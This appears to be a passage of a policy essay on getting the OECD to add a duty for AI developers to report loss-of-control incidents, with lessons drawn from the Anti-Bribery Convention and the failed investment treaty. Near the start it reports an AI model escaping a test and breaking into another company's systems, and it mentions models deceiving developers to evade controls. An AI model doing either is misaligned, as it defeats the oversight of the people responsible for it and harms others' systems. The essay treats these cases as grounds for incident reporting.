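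The strong version would still not bind governments, because it would be part of a Recommendation. It would be useful because legislators could copy a precise duty into law and the OECD could ask them a precise question.

The words "even if no harm results" matter most. California's law requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade controls. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm. The OpenAI model that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 would clearly fall under the strong version, whether or not it injured anybody.

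### Taking the proposal through the steps

The Digital Policy Committee is the right choice because its working party also handles the OECD's incident framework. A good sponsor would be a government that already requires some reporting, or plans to, since it would have to change little to follow the text. South Korea, which has its own AI law, or an EU member would fit. The best contact in the Secretariat is the officer who runs the incident work.

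Much of the language already exists in the OECD's definition of an AI hazard and the 2024 AI Principles. The 72-hour deadline comes from New York's law, while California allows 15 days unless somebody is in imminent danger. Only the sentence describing loss of control would be new, so the sponsor would probably spend most of her time on it.

As evidence, the sponsor could cite both the incidents in the OECD's monitor and those that companies have disclosed themselves. From 2027, California's emergency services office must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives. Delegates will want to know how many reports an authority would get and how many people it would need to read them, and California could supply some of the first real figures.

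Timing becomes a problem at the fifth step. The OECD plans its work in two-year periods, and the next should begin in January 2027. A new proposal would probably miss it, unless the committee treated the drafting as part of its existing work on incidents or a government made a voluntary contribution. The draft would then go through the Working Party, the committee and the Council.

For the seventh step, the sponsor should ask for a report within two years. For the eighth, she could ask two or three governments with reporting laws to examine each other's systems. They could test whether a company knows which office to call, how quickly the office responds, and whether a warning reaches the other governments.

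### Who would object

The United States is the most likely opponent under its current government. Its delegate would probably try to replace "require" with "encourage". The sponsor's best answer is that American developers already face reporting duties under state laws, and an international standard would extend similar duties to their foreign competitors. That argument may still fail with an administration that dislikes the state laws.

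Other objections would be more technical:

- Defence and intelligence ministries would ask for an exemption for national security.
- Companies would worry about leaks, lawsuits and having to report one event to several authorities.
- The European Commission would resist wording that conflicted with the AI Act's definitions and deadlines.
- Smaller countries would point out that they have no office able to assess a report.

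The sponsor can compromise by accepting a longer deadline, strict confidentiality, a single form for several authorities, or an office that small countries share. She should insist that companies report to a public authority and that the duty cover incidents during testing. If companies could choose whom to tell, they might not tell anyone who could act. If the duty excluded testing, governments would hear about many failures only after a system had harmed somebody.

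### How long it would take

The scheduled review of the AI Recommendation offers the most realistic date. If work began in January 2027, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Estimated date | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, wording and evidence | January 2027 to autumn 2028 | Experts took nearly two years to define AI incidents |
| Questionnaire and draft amendment | December 2028 to April 2029 | The same stage took about five months in 2023–24 |
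| Adoption by the Council | May 2029 | Deadline for the next report on the Recommendation |
| First new national laws | 2030 to 2032 | California took 19 months from a first bill, which the governor vetoed, to SB 53 |
| First report on the new duty | 2031, or 2034 under the standard clause | Two years if the sponsor's date survives; otherwise five |
| First peer reviews | 2032 or later | They need national systems to examine |

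The process could move much faster after a serious accident. The Council adopted the new definition of an AI system about three weeks after a joint session of the Working Party and committee approved it. The process could also take longer. Three committees began a data-access project in 2017, and the OECD still listed the resulting legal instrument as planned in May 2021. According to Business at OECD, the digital committee meets twice a year, so a delegation that needs until the next meeting to consult its capital can delay a text by about six months.

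Even under the main estimate, the first peer reviews would take place in 2032. Anyone who expects dangerous loss of control before then needs national laws sooner, and should use the OECD text to spread them.

### What accession reviews add

The OECD divides the review of a candidate country among its specialised committees. Each committee examines the candidate's laws and practices in its field and gives a formal opinion. The Council then decides whether to invite the country to join.

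Romania applied in April 2004, but the OECD opened accession talks with it only in 2022. By March 2026 it had favourable opinions from 23 of 25 committees, including those on digital policy and foreign bribery (Calea Europeană, *Oana Țoiu*). The Investment Committee gave the 24th on 2 April (Dumitrescu, *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*). An opinion covers intentions as well as existing law. The tax committee's opinion, for example, confirmed Romania's commitment and capacity to apply the OECD's tax instruments, as well as the alignment of its current policies with OECD standards (Ernst, *OECD’s Fiscal Affairs Committee issues formal opinion, key for Romania’s candidacy*).

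The OECD assesses candidates for membership against its instruments, including the AI Recommendation. Indonesia, for example, had not adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023 and entered the accession process in 2024. If the Recommendation included the strong version of the reporting duty, the digital committee could ask Indonesian officials which authority would receive a report and under what law. Candidates have good reason to answer properly, because any member can delay their invitation to join.

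This pressure has limits. It largely ends when the country joins, and existing members could demand a reporting system that they have never set up themselves. Few candidates host companies that train the most advanced models, so a new law might apply to nobody for years. The law would still help if such a company opened a laboratory there.

Accession reviews have also led the OECD to update its own standards. In the round that began in 2007, committees noticed that some of the standards they were asking candidates to meet were out of date. This led to the wider review of OECD instruments and, in July 2017, to the repeal of 32 of them, 12 per cent of the total.

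### How foreign bribery became routine business

The OECD's policy on foreign bribery began as a mild Recommendation and ended in regular inspections. The United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials in 1977, after a series of corporate scandals. American companies then complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes. Those complaints played a critical part in the American push for an international agreement, according to *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026).

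In May 1994, the OECD Council adopted a Recommendation that governments take steps against foreign bribery, though it did not require them to make it a crime. It assigned a working group to monitor them and set a review within three years. At the review, France and Germany wanted a treaty, while the United States feared that negotiating one would cause delay. A revised Recommendation in May 1997 combined the two approaches by setting deadlines for both national laws and a treaty. Governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention that December, and it entered into force in February 1999.

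UNSW's *OECD Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business* summarises the convention's three main obligations for governments: make foreign bribery a crime, investigate and where appropriate prosecute it, and stop companies from claiming bribes as tax deductions. Governments can do this within their own legal traditions, without copying American law, provided that the results are equivalent.

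Peer review keeps the subject on governments' agendas. Officials from two countries lead the review of a third. They send questions, visit the country, interview prosecutors and companies, and draft a report for the working group. The country under review can argue with the findings but cannot block them. Reviews have moved in phases from checking whether laws exist to checking whether anybody enforces them, with more weight on enforcement since Phase 3 began in 2010.

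### What studies find about the Convention's effect

Companies seldom admit to bribery, and those that fear prosecution have even more reason to lie. To get around this, Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used a survey method called a list experiment. Some managers see a list of activities and report only how many their company has done. Other managers get the same list with bribery added. If the average is 1.50 for the short list and 1.75 for the longer one, about 25 per cent of the companies paid bribes, although no manager has admitted to anything.

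One study used surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam from 2010 to 2016 to compare changes in bribery between companies from countries in the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and other foreign companies. Before Phase 3 of the Convention's monitoring, companies from Convention countries were slightly more likely to bribe. Afterwards, the share of them paying bribes when they entered the market fell by nearly 20 percentage points, while bribery by the other companies rose. The decline came mainly from the few countries that actively enforced the rules. The results for government contracts were unclear.

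Crippa and colleagues looked for the same pattern worldwide, using more than 1,000 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. Where companies from countries under Phase 3 faced little competition from others, their bribery fell by an amount roughly equal to its earlier average. Where competition was strong, companies outside the stricter regime bribed more. At the highest levels of competition, there were nearly twice as many added cases as prevented ones.

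This "leakage" complicates the Vietnamese result. Jensen and Malesky used the rise among other foreign companies to estimate what would have happened without the Convention. If the Convention caused part of that rise, the gap between the two groups overstates how much good it did. The worldwide study is also limited because it can count only cases that somebody discovered.

Together the studies give fairly good evidence that peer review backed by prosecution changed what companies did, although it took a long time. Sixteen years passed between the 1994 Recommendation and the start of Phase 3. They also suggest that an AI rule could push risky work towards countries that have not accepted it. A duty to report incidents would probably move less work abroad than a ban on bribes, because a developer does not lose a contract to a competitor by filing a report.

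The policy has also faced a change of government in the country that started it. In February 2025 the US Justice Department paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law. By June it had ended the pause and closed half its older cases, according to Compliance Week's Aaron Nicodemus (2025). The law and the Convention survived, but other governments could not make American prosecutors bring a case.

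### Why the investment agreement collapsed

While the bribery talks were succeeding, the OECD failed in a much larger effort to negotiate the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. Its ministers opened negotiations in May 1995 on this binding treaty to protect companies that invest abroad. Governments would have had to treat foreign investors at least as well as domestic ones and compensate them for expropriation. An investor who thought a government had broken the rules could have taken it to international arbitration.

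The negotiators planned to finish in two years but disagreed about basic points. France and Canada wanted to exempt culture. European governments objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that used confiscated property in Cuba. The EU wanted to keep special treatment for investment among its members, and governments argued over labour and environmental standards. As delegations added exceptions, business groups lost interest in the treaty.

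The public learned the details in early 1997, when campaigners obtained a leaked draft and put it on the internet. Hundreds of organisations joined the campaign online. They could point to the American company Ethyl, which had used similar rules in the North American Free Trade Agreement to challenge Canada's restrictions on a fuel additive. Canada settled the case in July 1998, paying the company and lifting the restrictions.

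Ministers had paused the talks that April. In October the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that France would not return to them, and in December the OECD confirmed that they were over.

Campaigners often claim credit for the collapse of the talks. The economist Edward Graham argued in *Fighting the Wrong Enemy* (2000) that the talks were already in deep trouble because governments could not agree. The sequence of events partly supports him, since several of their disputes had nothing to do with the campaign. But the protests made it easier for a French government to leave and harder for any other government to save the treaty.

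Differences between the bribery and investment talks help explain both results. The bribery talks concerned one practice that few governments wanted to defend in public, and they began with a non-binding text. The investment treaty was binding from the start and covered almost every industry. It was also written by 29 mostly rich countries, which hoped that poorer ones would sign later.

The reporting proposal is closer to the bribery case because it concerns a single duty. Its sponsor could lose that advantage by adding licensing, liability and limits on computing power to the same amendment. She should also publish the draft early, because companies and campaigners will assume the worst if they first see it through a leak.

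### Does routine dilute a policy?

A serious objection to this approach is that a text every member accepts will contain only what the most reluctant member can tolerate. Officials may then spend years reporting on a provision that never required much. This would happen with the weak version of the reporting duty, because each government could describe its workshops and websites, and the OECD could truthfully record progress.

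The bribery case answers part of the objection, because it shows that a weak text can be a useful start if it includes a way to strengthen it. The 1994 text was also weak, but it named a group to monitor governments and set a date to revisit the subject. Within four years, governments had signed a treaty.

However, the United States pushed for stricter rules on foreign bribery. On AI, it is now the government most likely to resist them, so a review in 2031 might leave the text unchanged or weaken it. Routine work can also lapse. By May 2021, the OECD's committees had completed 107 of the 179 actions they first proposed in their review of standards. Some committees were short of money or had put other subjects first. The environment committee alone had more than 46 legal instruments to look after, and the OECD acknowledged that regular reports on each could take time from more urgent work.

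A sponsor should decide the minimum she will accept before the negotiation begins. For the reporting duty, a reasonable minimum is a public authority that receives reports, coverage of incidents during tests, and a date for the first review. If delegates remove any of these, she would do better to withdraw the amendment, because governments could cite the weakened version as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

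If the proposal were withdrawn, the willing governments could still adopt a Declaration, as ministers did in December 2022 for principles on government access to personal data held by companies. The Secretariat could also propose the duty as guidance or add a question to the G7 reporting form. Both would have less authority, but the wording could stay precise.

### Keeping a proposal ready for a crisis

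Some advocates think that patient committee work matters less than being ready for a crisis. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* draws on the American economist's claim that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what governments then do depends "on the ideas that are lying around". The post accepts this claim at about 90 per cent strength but doubts that crises are the only cause of change.

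The OECD's well-timed definition of an AI system supports the idea, and Kingdon's theory of policy windows leads to the same advice.

The history of anti-bribery rules is less encouraging. The scandals of the 1970s led quickly to an American law, and the United States sought an agreement at the United Nations in the same decade. But other governments did not see the crisis as their own, and they took nearly two more decades to sign a treaty. An AI accident in one country could likewise prompt action only there, especially if other governments blame a single careless company.

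A defeated policy idea can return in a stronger form. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced his first AI safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it seven months later. Wiener returned with SB 53, which became law in September 2025 after negotiations with the industry, the governor's office and advocacy groups, according to 80,000 Hours.

Committee work and crisis preparation also require much the same documents. For the reporting duty, these would be the draft amendment, a one-page explanation, a list of national authorities and a cost estimate. A sponsor who has already taken them as far as the Working Party can ask for an urgent session after an accident. If drafting starts only on the day of the accident, governments will probably choose something else before the documents are ready.

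### How to tell whether the OECD caused a national policy

If the Council adopts the strong version in 2029 and ten countries pass reporting laws by 2032, the OECD could not fairly take credit for all ten laws, because some governments would have acted anyway. The governments that most wanted such a law would also have been the keenest to sign the text. Crippa and colleagues describe this self-selection as an obstacle to measuring whether international agreements work.

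Similar wording is not enough to show how a policy spread from one place to another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. It checked which of 23 types of information each list requested, then tested whether lists launched within two years of each other were more alike than lists launched further apart. It found no significant pattern of convergence, and it warns that similar lists may reflect similar administrative needs. Tracing a policy's spread requires evidence of contact, such as a copied template, technical help or a record of why officials chose a design.

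For the reporting duty, the following evidence would be persuasive, especially in combination:

- The ministry had no plan for such a law before the OECD text, and its drafting papers cite the text as a reason for starting one.
- The law contains an unusual feature of the OECD version, such as the duty to report an escape during testing that harmed nobody.
- Officials changed a draft after an OECD review or accession opinion criticised it.
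- Countries that adhered to the text passed such laws more often than similar countries that did not, after allowing for earlier differences between them.
- The government accepted a cost that it had previously refused, such as paying for an office to receive reports.

Researchers should leave EU members out of the comparison or treat them separately, because the AI Act already requires some reporting there. They should also check whether a local accident or an American state law is a simpler explanation.

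A new law would still not prove that developers report their failures. Researchers could survey engineers at AI companies using the list experiment from the bribery studies. Some engineers would get a list of ordinary events at work, and others would get the same list with "my team did not report a loss-of-control incident" added. If the estimated share of engineers with an unreported incident fell in countries that adopted the reporting duty and stayed level elsewhere, the OECD would have much better evidence than a count of new laws.
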